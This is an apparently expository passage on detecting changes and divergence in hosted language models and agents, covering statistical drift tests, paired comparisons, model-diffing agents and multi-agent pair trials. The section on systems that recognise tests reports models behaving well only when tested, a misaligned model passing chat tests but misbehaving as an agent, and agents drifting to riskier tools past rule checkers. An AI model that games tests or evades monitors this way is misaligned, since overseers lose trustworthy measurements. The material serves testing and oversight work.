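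The low cost allowed the team to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for over four months. For this, they replaced the p-value with an alarm rule. Each hour, they computed $S$ between the latest 24 replies and the previous 24, which compares one day with the day before. They raised an alarm only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, taken over 100 values. The first condition filters out small shifts. It is strict, because a shift of 1.0 means that a token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7, assuming the logarithms are natural, as is usual. The second condition prevents constant alarms from endpoints that are always noisy.

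The rule flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details. Without confirmed cases, nobody can say how many of the 37 were false alarms. The threshold of 1.0 probably also missed many small changes of the kind the method detects in the laboratory.

Comparing adjacent days detects sudden changes better than gradual ones. If an update moves the average log-probability by 3 overnight, $S$ reaches about 3 a day later, when one window holds only old replies and the other only new ones. If the same change is spread evenly over 60 days, each day differs from the day before by only 0.05. $S$ then stays far below 1.0, and the daily 0.05 is absorbed into the recent average that the rule compares new values with, so the full change happens without an alarm. A comparison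 with replies stored on the first day would show the full change of 3 by the end.

Many customers cannot use the method because only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

### B3IT and nearly tied tokens

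B3IT (black-box border input tracking) needs only the text that a system returns. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", which are prompts for which two or more next tokens are almost tied for first place. Suppose only two tokens matter and the model's raw score for the first exceeds that for the second by $g$. At temperature $T$, the model chooses the first with probability

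$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

With an exact tie, $p$ is 50%. If an update then moves $g$ to 0.01, $p$ becomes 50.25% at temperature 1, and detecting the difference would take hundreds of thousands of answers. At temperature 0.001, $p$ becomes 99.995%, and a few answers are enough. If the first token had started with a lead of 2, the model would choose it practically every time before and after the update, so the test would not detect the change. The paper proves more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change to the weights becomes easy to detect at a tie and impossible elsewhere.

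To find border inputs, the team sends an endpoint many very short prompts, three times each at temperature zero, and keeps those whose answers don't all begin with the same token. Rounding and serving noise create many ties for the most likely first token, though exact ties should almost never happen in theory. The team then stores 50 answers to each of five border inputs. Each later check collects three new answers per input and averages the total variation distance between new and stored answers across the inputs.

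The averaging matters because three answers are a very small sample. If an input used to give two tokens equally often, three new answers from an unchanged system will all be the same token a quarter of the time. The expected distance is 0.25 for the unchanged system and 0.5 for one that now always gives one of the two tokens. Averaging over five inputs and several checks is enough to tell these apart. In a trial on 53 endpoints over 23 days, the team counted a change only if the daily average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four, and found eight changes. One matches the public change log of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

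The team found border inputs on about three-quarters of the 131 endpoints it searched. The search failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token is hidden too. Border inputs for one model rarely work on another, so a tester may have to search again after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids repeating the search by using one fixed set of prompts for all endpoints, with a statistical method designed for continuous monitoring.

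The table compares the methods on two sets of slightly altered open-weight models. AUC is the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Models altered | Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
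| Five | 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.88 | $332 |
| Five | Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Nine | B3IT | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Nine | Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | 0.88 | $67 |

The same group designed the benchmark as well as log-probability tracking and B3IT, so an independent comparison would be useful. The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap considerably, so the accuracy advantage of log-probability tracking is uncertain, but the cost difference of more than two thousand times is clear.

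### Whether a detected change matters

None of these detectors shows whether a change is harmful. Log-probability tracking cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. On one endpoint, it raised an alarm when the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens to text. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with differences in accuracy on programming problems and found only a moderate relationship ($R^2 = 0.39$).

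Detectors also differ in what they count as a change. *AgentProv* (2026) introduces a test of which tools an agent chooses, and compares it with two tests of the text a model writes. On the same nine endpoints, the tool test found no difference in seven cases, Model Equality Testing found none in one, and the other text test found none in two. The tests may all be right, because a hidden instruction from the provider can change a model's wording without changing its choice of tools. The retailer would care more about the choice of tools. It would be sensible to run a cheap detector every hour, and to run the full probe set of timber orders when the detector raises an alarm.

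The one-token test should not be the only trigger, because a pass covers only what the test sampled. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) makes this point about Model Equality Testing, and the one-token test covers even less. If a provider makes answers shorter by changing only when the model stops writing, the first token stays the same. Averages can also hide a change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured a hosted model in June and August under a pinned model name. One component of the model's bias had halved, a related one was exactly the same, and the model had begun to refuse two veterinary questions. Kaplan found in a preliminary run that an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not move, although two of them had clearly shifted.

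A pass also holds only for the settings the tester used. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, and then asked whether it would take more money, access or autonomy than its task needed. When the model reasoned before answering, its rate of declining was within 3 percentage points of that of a copy trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the rate was 30 points lower. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. If the retailer's agent reasons at length about large orders and not at all about small ones, the tester needs a separate baseline for each.

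### Drift that breaks no rule

Many firms watch their agents by checking each action against rules. The retailer's rules might allow orders only from approved suppliers and only up to £20,000. Suppose the agent used to ask three suppliers for quotes before most orders, but after several updates usually orders straight from the first. The rule checker would not report this change, because every order is still permitted.

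Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, proves that no analysis of the checker's reports alone can solve this. The checker returns "no violation" both for a sequence of actions that the firm expected when it approved the agent and for an unexpected sequence that breaks no rule, so anything computed from its output alone must treat the two alike. The proof assumes that the rules judge actions one at a time, which Fernandez says is true of every practical system. That claim seems too strong, since monthly spending caps and limits on the rate of requests take many actions into account, although they catch only the patterns that somebody thought to limit.

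Fernandez also simulated an agent with six tools. In one scenario, the share of its actions that used safe tools fell gradually from 75% to 15%, and it mostly used moderate-risk tools instead. Across three such scenarios of 1,000 steps each, the rule checker found no violations. It could not have found any, because the simulated agent had no forbidden tools and never delegated deeply enough to break the other rule.

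The comparison of two monitors in shorter runs is more informative. One monitor compared the agent's recent actions with a frozen record of its first 50 steps, and the other compared them with the agent's own accumulating history. As the agent moved from safe tools to riskier ones, the second monitor's score rose to 0.39 and then fell to 0.27, because its history had filled up with the new behaviour. The first monitor took about 200 steps from the start of the drift to reach its alarm threshold, but its score was still rising at the end. The drift was scripted, and a further test with a real agent framework used a simple stand-in for the language model. The experiment therefore shows how a moving reference can make drift harder to detect, but not how often real agents drift this way.

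An isolated test can catch this kind of drift if it also records what the agent does, such as how often it gets three quotes before placing an order.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and an update can change that difference. Suppose the retailer's old agent exceeds its budget on 10% of orders, both in tests and in live work. The new agent never exceeds its budget when it recognises a test, but otherwise exceeds it on 20% of orders. If it recognises nine out of ten probes, the tester measures a rate of 2% and concludes that the update improved the agent, although the rate in live work has doubled.

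There is evidence that models can behave differently when they recognise a test, but less evidence that they commonly do. Kaplan's review describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to do so. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. A related problem arises when the probes resemble the prompts used in safety training. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model further safety training on chat prompts, it looked safe in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

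Kaplan also checked whether the models recognised the probes as tests. Two AI graders rated the probes 6 out of 7, on average, for how much they looked like tests. But across 30 questions about self-interest, those that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others. In most conditions, the models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning on 11% to 15% of probes. In one condition they did so on 75%, and that condition showed no drift. This is mildly reassuring, but nearly all the questions looked like tests, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the models would behave with real users.

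Testers can make a test harder to recognise by using real past orders as probes and by presenting them through the same tools and messages as live work. They can also compare probe results with logs of similar live orders. A large gap would be a warning that the system may behave differently when tested. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider, too, could identify the one-letter queries used in log-probability tracking and use the old model to answer only those, although it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

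A test covers only the system that took it, even if no system can recognise it as a test. The retailer's and the supplier's agents can both pass every test against their own past behaviour and still answer the same question differently, because they may have disagreed from the start.

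## Comparing the answers of two systems

To find out whether the retailer's and the supplier's agents read orders the same way, a tester can run a pair comparison, which gives both agents the same orders. This is more precise than comparing overall scores from different orders, because an unusually hard order tends to lower both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

### Same inputs, same settings, repeated answers

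Both agents must receive identically worded prompts. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that for six models, differences between runs accounted for up to 11% of the variance in errors. Some of those runs used different versions of the prompt. A tester who words the prompt differently for each agent could mistake the resulting variation for a difference between the agents.

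Settings are harder to match, because a provider may ignore them. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree, and then repeated the questions at temperature zero. For 47 of them, the answers varied as much as before. When Parikh switched off reasoning, 22 of 25 models gave less conventional answers. The tester should therefore measure each agent's noise floor separately, even if the requested settings are identical.

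A tester who wants to know how the two agents differ in service should run each with its own live instructions and settings. Matching the settings would instead test whether the underlying models differ.

Each agent should answer every order several times in independent runs. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable links between one model's errors on different questions when the answers were drawn independently, but links appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or worked examples. If errors are linked, 400 orders provide less evidence than 400 independent ones, and a test that ignores this will raise too many false alarms.

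### Testing the differences

Suppose the tester knows the correct dispatch date for 400 past orders and, to keep the example simple, asks each agent once.

| | Supplier's agent right | Supplier's agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's agent right | 340 | 26 | 366 |
| Retailer's agent wrong | 12 | 22 | 34 |
| Total | 352 | 48 | 400 |

The retailer's agent is right on 91.5% of orders and the supplier's on 88%. McNemar's test ignores the 362 orders on which both are right or both are wrong, because these can't show which agent is more accurate. If the agents are equally accurate, each of the other 38 orders is as likely to favour one agent as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

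$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(26-12)^2}{26+12} \approx 5.2$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of orders that only one agent gets right. A value above 3.84 counts as a difference at a 5% false alarm rate. An exact coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of 0.034. If the tester had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of orders, the p-value would have been about 0.10 and the difference would have looked like chance.

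The standard error of the 3.5-point difference is about 1.5 points, so the 90% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 6.0. With a tolerance of 5 points, the tester can conclude that the agents differ in accuracy but not that the difference is small enough to accept.

McNemar's test, like a comparison of accuracy, can miss disagreements that cancel out. It also doesn't distinguish two agents that give the same wrong date from two that give different wrong dates. The tester should therefore report the disagreement rate as well.

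To test for divergence, the tester also needs both agents' stored answers to the same orders from an earlier date. Suppose the agents disagreed on 30 of the 400 orders in January and disagree on 54 now, because 36 disagreements are new and 12 have disappeared. If neither agent had changed, noise would create and remove disagreements equally often, so the same formula applies and gives $(36-12)^2/48 = 12$, with a p-value of about 0.0005. This reasoning fails if the tester picked the orders because the agents agreed on them in January, since noise could then only add disagreements.

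With repeated answers, the tester can average each agent's results for every order and use a permutation test, this time shuffling the agents' names within each order. Parikh used this method to compare two Claude models on 96 categories, with eight answers each. The test compared their surprisal, which is higher when a model's answers are rarer among the other models' answers. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.57 bits higher than Claude Sonnet 5, so its answers were typically about two-thirds as common. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 shuffles produced a gap that large. The difference was also stable in some categories. For example, Fable named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs.

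### Agreement beyond chance

A tester may also want one number for how alike two systems are. Raw agreement is a poor choice because it rises with accuracy. If two systems are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If each were right 50% of the time, they would match on only 50%.

A measure called error consistency corrects for this. It takes the share of questions on which both systems are right or both are wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, and compares it with the share expected from unrelated systems with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$:

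$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

In the table above, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.905 and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.815, so $k$ is 0.49. The agents show about half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that error consistency treats any two wrong answers as a match. It also ignores how confident each system is. Their own measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), keeps the formula for $k$ but changes both ingredients. For multiple-choice questions,

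$$c_{\text{obs}} = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2) \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \frac{1}{m_x - 1}$$

Here $p_1(o)$ is the probability that system 1 assigns to option $o$, $\bar p_1$ is the average probability it assigns to the correct option, and $m_x$ is the number of options for question $x$. The last factor is based on the assumption that unrelated systems spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If the probabilities are unavailable, the tester can set them to 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest.

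Suppose each order offers five possible dates, and the agents chose the same wrong date on 16 of the 22 orders that both got wrong. Then $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 356/400, or 0.89, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.808, and CAPA is 0.43. A value of zero means the agents agree as often as unrelated systems of the same accuracy would, and a negative value means they agree less often. Even identical systems score below 1 if they are uncertain. If both give one date with 80% probability and another with 20%, their answers match on only 68% of draws. Each agent's agreement with itself is therefore a useful benchmark.

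CAPA doesn't correct for the difficulty of individual questions. Suppose half the orders are easy and both agents always get them right, while on the hard half each agent is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. Each agent's accuracy is 80%, so the expected match is 68%. The actual match is 100% on easy orders and 52% on hard ones, an average of 76%. Error consistency is then 0.25, although the agents' only similarity is that both do worse on the same orders.

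In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) allowed for question difficulty and found that much of the excess agreement reported in earlier work shrank, and some turned slightly negative. But this correction can also hide real similarity. The researchers trained 40 random forests (a standard prediction method) on census data. When analysed alone, the forests looked unrelated, because the correction attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions. Their similarity appeared only when the analysis included other kinds of model. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the baseline on theoretical grounds and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines. A tester who follows one pair over time on a fixed probe set has an easier task, since a rise in agreement can't come from a change in the questions.

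### Opposite and shared movement

Suppose the tester measures how often each agent reads an unlabelled deadline as the day the timber must arrive. Both agents start at 70%. The tester allows each agent to drift by up to 5 percentage points and the gap between them to grow by up to 5 points.

| | Retailer's agent | Supplier's agent | Drift of each | Gap | Isolated tests | Pair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
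| At the start | 70% | 70% | none | 0 | | |
| Opposite movement | 74% | 66% | 4 points | 8 points | pass | fail |
| Shared movement | 82% | 82% | 12 points | 0 | fail | pass |

When the two agents drift in opposite directions, each firm correctly reports that its own agent has changed by less than 5 points. But the agents now read at least 8 orders in 100 differently, which only the pair comparison detects, and some of the timber in those orders will arrive late.

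If the retailer's and supplier's agents change in the same way, which could happen if both firms rent the same model and its provider updates it, the pair comparison finds no gap. The two firms may have no trouble with each other, but if the haulage firm's agent started at 70% and hasn't changed, it now reads at least 12 orders in 100 differently from both. Until someone also compares the haulage firm's agent, only the isolated tests against the starting versions detect the change.

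If each firm sets a stricter tolerance of 2.5 points for its agent's drift, the gap between the agents cannot grow by more than 5 points, but the firms will reject many harmless updates. Even the strictest tolerance for the gap would not let a pair comparison detect two agents moving together. Both kinds of test are necessary because each can detect changes that the other misses.

The percentages in the table are true rates, which a tester can only estimate. To have a 50% chance of confirming that a 4-point drift is within a 5-point tolerance, the tester would need about 11,000 independent answers from each version, or fewer if the tester matches the two versions' answers order by order.

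Equal rates can again hide disagreement on individual orders. If two agents start with the same readings and both move to 82% by changing their readings of different orders, they then disagree on 24% of all orders.

If both firms run their isolated tests on the same probe set, they can compare the two agents without further runs by agreeing to share the answers. The isolated tests also show which agent changed, which can't be determined from the gap between their answers alone.

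### Model diffing agents

All these comparisons depend on someone choosing the right questions. A model diffing agent is an AI agent that instead writes its own prompts to look for differences between two models. Earlier methods mostly compare models on a fixed set of prompts or examine their internal workings. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, 2026) reports that having a language model describe the differences works about as well as a method based on the models' internals, and typically finds more abstract differences. An Anthropic Fellows project has extended model diffing to models with entirely different architectures, as two firms with different suppliers would have.

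In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind describes an agent that can request up to five answers to each prompt from both models, over at most ten turns. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to report no difference if its ideas fail further checks. The team ran it 50 times on each pair of models. The agent found, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, whereas Gemini 3 Pro offered them only if the user mentioned self-harm. It also found that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ended every response with an extra line break, even when told not to, which could matter to a firm whose software reads the output.

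The team checked the agent in cases where it knew the right answer. When both models were the same, the agent reported a difference only occasionally. The team also gave one of two identical models a hidden instruction that applied only to certain prompts, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent often worked out some or all of the rule, and it was better at identifying the changed behaviour than its trigger. It did worse on at least one rare condition. When the model switched to British spelling only for prompts containing spelling errors, which none of the starting prompts had, in one run the agent reported an unrelated difference in how the models described themselves.

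For subtle changes, comparing two models almost always worked better than auditing one. In one test, a model reversed its usual indentation in Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent comparing the two models noticed that one indented by four spaces and the other by two, although it missed the connection with animals. An auditor that saw only the changed model instead reported that its stories kept reusing the same character names. Two-space and four-space indentation are both normal, so the difference was hard to notice without a second model. Similarly, reading "deadline" as an arrival date isn't strange by itself, so it would be hard to notice in an agent tested alone.

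The agent did worse on a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume that its user was a woman. It reported several differences from the original, such as shorter answers and fewer reminders that it was an AI, and those that the team checked seemed to be true. But it did not find the hidden assumption. Google DeepMind attributes this to the test model, whose training had caused other, more obvious changes. That explanation is plausible, but testers could have the same problem with a real update, which can also change many things at once, and the most obvious change need not be the most important.

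This was only one such model, and the team calls the work a proof of concept. For now, diffing agents look most useful for suggesting what to test. The tester should check each suggestion on new prompts with a paired test, because an agent that runs 50 times has many chances to mistake noise for a difference.

### Whether models are becoming more alike

If separately developed models are converging, their answers may shift in the same direction more often and in opposite directions less often. Whether the models are converging depends on what researchers compare.

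Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on harder questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in 130 models using CAPA, a measure of model similarity.

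Question difficulty may explain part of this. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a major factor. After allowing for difficulty, Jo and colleagues could no longer tell whether the models in the smaller of Kim's two collections were unusually alike. They still found shared behaviour in the larger collection, mostly among models from the same developer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for how often other models chose each wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, shared mistakes still exceeded chance, with an average score of about 0.14 out of a maximum of 1. But their baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so some of that excess may still come from questions that are hard for every model.

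These studies compare stronger models with weaker ones, so they give only indirect evidence of a trend over time. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance between the embeddings of answers from different companies' models, using 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the task was to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, the distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On a broader set of open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

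Embeddings can exaggerate similarity, because answers to the same prompt share a topic. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas passed the similarity threshold used in an influential earlier paper. The earlier paper's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity was real. This criticism applies more to the level of similarity than to Patel's trend, since the prompts stayed the same throughout.

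A stronger reason for doubt is that other measures have moved in the opposite direction. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen open-weight models from five families, one per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, in line with Patel's result, but the distance measured by matching answers sentence by sentence rose by 9.6%. The sentence-level measure also correlated better with people's judgements of similar meaning (0.61 against 0.42). Models became more alike in their use of lists, but less alike in length, vocabulary and how they opened and closed their answers. Repeated answers from the same model became more alike on most measures.

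Results for one-word answers are also mixed. In Parikh's survey, "oak" made up 95% of all answers to "Name a tree". Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than older ones, but several of the latest Claude models reversed that trend. Parikh found no clear overall trend after separating small models from large ones.

The evidence suggests that models are converging in the general content of their answers but not in the details. For the timber firms, details such as dates matter more. Averages across models are also a poor guide to a particular pair. According to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), one group of leading models had an average correlation of 0.90 in how far their answers deviated across 62 tasks, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. These studies also test models without the instructions, tools and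 memory that each firm adds to its agent.

Shared mistakes also limit what a tester can conclude when two agents agree. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that agreement between similar systems can look like confirmation when they are all wrong in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Even when the retailer's and supplier's agents give the same dispatch dates, the tester still needs to check some of them against what the customer ordered.

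## Running two systems together and testing against reference agents

A pair comparison shows whether two agents answer the same questions in the same way. In service, however, the agents mostly respond to each other, so a small difference in one message can change the rest of the exchange. A tester needs to run them together in a pair trial to find out whether they can complete an order.

### Why good agents can fail together

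Agents that are equally good at a task can still fail at it together if they rely on different conventions. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues used the same method to train 12 agents to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and exchange hints. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard a card, but the partner took the hint as a signal to play a different card.

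Two language models can interpret the same signal differently, even though they learn from much of the same text. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a simple game to test whether models share conventions. One player sees a cat or a dog and has to let the other know which it is. The first player can switch a light on or off for free, or give up 5 points to show the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Without an agreed code, a guess based on the light is right half the time and earns nothing on average, so it is better to show the animal and earn a net 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 read it as "dog". In their written reasoning, both models treated their own choice as the usual or natural one.

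Two copies of the same model can have this problem too. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was identical, the model paid to show the animal in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It nearly always switched the light on, whichever animal it saw. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, also paid far less often than GPT-5.2. A shared set of written principles for such situations did help, leading the agents to choose the safe option consistently. A shared definition of "deadline" could help the timber firms in the same way.

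Replacing an agent with a more capable one can make a team perform worse. *TeamTR* (2026) describes a team of language models that had trained together. When a model with 8 billion parameters replaced one with 1.5 billion, the team's score on a set of competition maths problems immediately dropped by 18%. Aligning the new model on 500 sample contexts before training resumed largely removed the drop.

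But two systems sometimes need to give different answers. If two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor and both always wait, neither gets through, so one has to behave differently. The retailer's and supplier's agents can also value the timber differently and still agree on a price.

### Designing a pair trial

To judge a pair fairly, testers need to know what each agent can do alone. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents separate maps of the same maze, each with about half the squares hidden, and required them to agree on every move. As controls, they had each model solve mazes alone, 100 times with the full map and 100 times with both partial maps. The second control is useful because about a third of the models did noticeably worse when the information was split, even without a partner. Each model then worked with a copy of itself in 100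 trials, and selected pairs of different models worked together in at least 50.

Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than alone. In one trial with two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave positions as row and column and the other read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same either way, so the misunderstanding was not obvious at first. Some pairs recovered from disagreements. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move, Grok 3 Mini went back over the map with it, and Gemini corrected its mistake.

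The order of speaking also matters. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, where 1 means they reached the goal. When o3 spoke first, it spelled out a coordinate system and asked for the missing squares, but when it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style. A tester should therefore run both orders, unless one agent always speaks first in deployment. If either agent could act as buyer or seller, the tester should swap those roles too.

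Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, express the cost of working together as one number:

$$\text{joint loss} = \text{score alone with all the information} - \text{score as a pair}$$

Pairs of different models are compared with the stronger model's solo score. The experiments covered 11 models and 32 tasks that a single agent can usually solve, with 50 runs of each. The weakest models lost roughly half of their solo success when they worked in pairs, and stronger models lost less. In failed conversations, agents often stated facts that neither had received, didn't ask for what they were missing, or accepted a partner's answer without checking it. Instructions that targeted these faults recovered a substantial part of the loss.

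For a solo control in the timber chain, one agent would have to see both firms' stock, prices and limits. The firms can use invented figures for the trial to avoid disclosing real ones. They should also agree beforehand on what counts as success, such as timber delivered to the yard on the right day at a price within both firms' limits.

To measure the effect of updates, the tester runs every combination of old and new versions on the same orders. Suppose these are the shares of orders that succeed:

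| | Supplier's old version | Supplier's new version |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's old version | 95% | 94% |
| Retailer's new version | 94% | 80% |

Each update by itself lowers the success rate by 1 point. If the two effects were additive, the new versions would succeed together on 93% of orders. They succeed on only 80%, so running the new versions together loses a further 13 points. If each firm tests its new version only against its partner's old one, neither will find this further loss.

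Such an effect takes many conversations to measure, because the estimate combines four success rates, each with its own chance error. With 100 independent conversations per combination, the standard error of the 13-point figure is about 6 points, and the smallest effect detectable with 80% power is about 16 points. With 400 per combination, the smallest detectable effect is about 8 points. The tester should count whole conversations, not messages, because messages in the same conversation depend on one another.

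### Switching models in mid-conversation

A new version may also have to continue work that another model began, for example if the retailer's provider updates its model halfway through a negotiation. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured the effect of such switches among nine models. One model wrote every reply except the last, which a second model wrote. The baseline was the second model's score when it wrote every reply itself.

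The team ran every ordered pair on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. CoQA asks a series of questions about a passage, and the score was the word overlap between the last answer and the correct one. Multi-IF adds instructions over three turns, such as a required keyword or format, and a conversation succeeds only if it satisfies all of them.

On Multi-IF, switching changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 points. Of the 72 switches between different models, 18 had a statistically significant effect on Multi-IF and 16 on CoQA, whereas chance alone would produce about 4 on each. The effect also depended on the direction of the switch. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate was 7.6 points below its baseline when it finished conversations that GPT-5-nano had begun, while GPT-5-nano's was 9.6 points above its own baseline in the reverse case.

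Some of the gains on Multi-IF may come from the earlier model doing better, since the score also depends on how well it followed the first instructions. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) addresses this problem in tests of agents by separately analysing cases in which both models had the same successes and failures before the switch. CoQA is less affected, because only the last answer counts and the passage stays available throughout. DeepSeek-V3.2 still scored lower on it after replies from each of the other eight models than after its own, by up to 4.5 points out of 100. Khraishi and colleagues think that a later model sometimes accepts the earlier answers and stays consistent with them instead of rereading the passage.

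They also split the effect of a switch into separate contributions:

$$\Delta_{A \to B} = \mu + \alpha_A + \beta_B + \varepsilon_{AB}$$

$\Delta_{A \to B}$ is the change in score when model $B$ takes over from model $A$, and $\mu$ is the average change over all pairs. $\alpha_A$ is the influence of the earlier model, $\beta_B$ is the susceptibility of the later model, and $\varepsilon_{AB}$ is the effect specific to that pair. When the team predicted each switch from the others, influence and susceptibility together accounted for 70% of the variance on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. The pair-specific effect can still matter. Without it, the formula predicts that GPT-5-nano will gain 10.4 points on Multi-IF when it takes over from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the actual gain was 6.1.

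The 70% may be somewhat too high. All eight switches to a given model share one baseline, so if that model scored well by chance in the baseline runs, it will seem to do worse with every partner. The team also reused each earlier model's replies with every later model, so chance variation in those replies affects a whole row of results. Repeating the runs would show how much this matters. A model's susceptibility on one benchmark was also a poor guide to its susceptibility on the other, with a correlation of about 0.2, compared with about 0.6 for influence. The retailer would therefore need to measure susceptibility on its own orders.

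Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying stored conversations through the new version before an update and comparing the results with the baseline. Once the update is live, they recommend recording which model wrote each reply and closely watching the first replies after the switch. Their experiment switched models only before the final reply, but a real update can arrive at any time, so the tester should vary the switching point, as *The Handoff Tax* (2026) does.

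### Agents that take on their partner's role

A pair trial can miss serious failures if it checks only whether the agents finish the task. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and supply contracts. They combined 22 customer agents with 3 seller agents and ran each of the 66 configurations at least ten times. With a set of medical consultations, this came to more than 2,500 conversations.

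The team looked for echoing, in which an agent abandons its own role and mirrors its partner's. One customer agent, running on o3, was supposed to buy industrial supplies, but partway through it sent the seller a formal offer to supply 100,000 battery cells at $3.20 each. In another conversation, a car buyer's agent offered to include a backup camera and named a price, as if it worked for the dealer, and the dealer's agent accepted.

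The researchers looked for echoing only in the roughly 93% of conversations that ended in a completed transaction, and found it in 5% to 70% of them, depending on the customer's model. The rate also varied with the kind of deal, with GPT-4o echoing in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Reasoning helped little. Models that reasoned before replying had an average rate of 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for those that did not. Explicit instructions to represent only the customer's interests didn't solve the problem either. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, so a trial that stopped after five turns would miss most cases.

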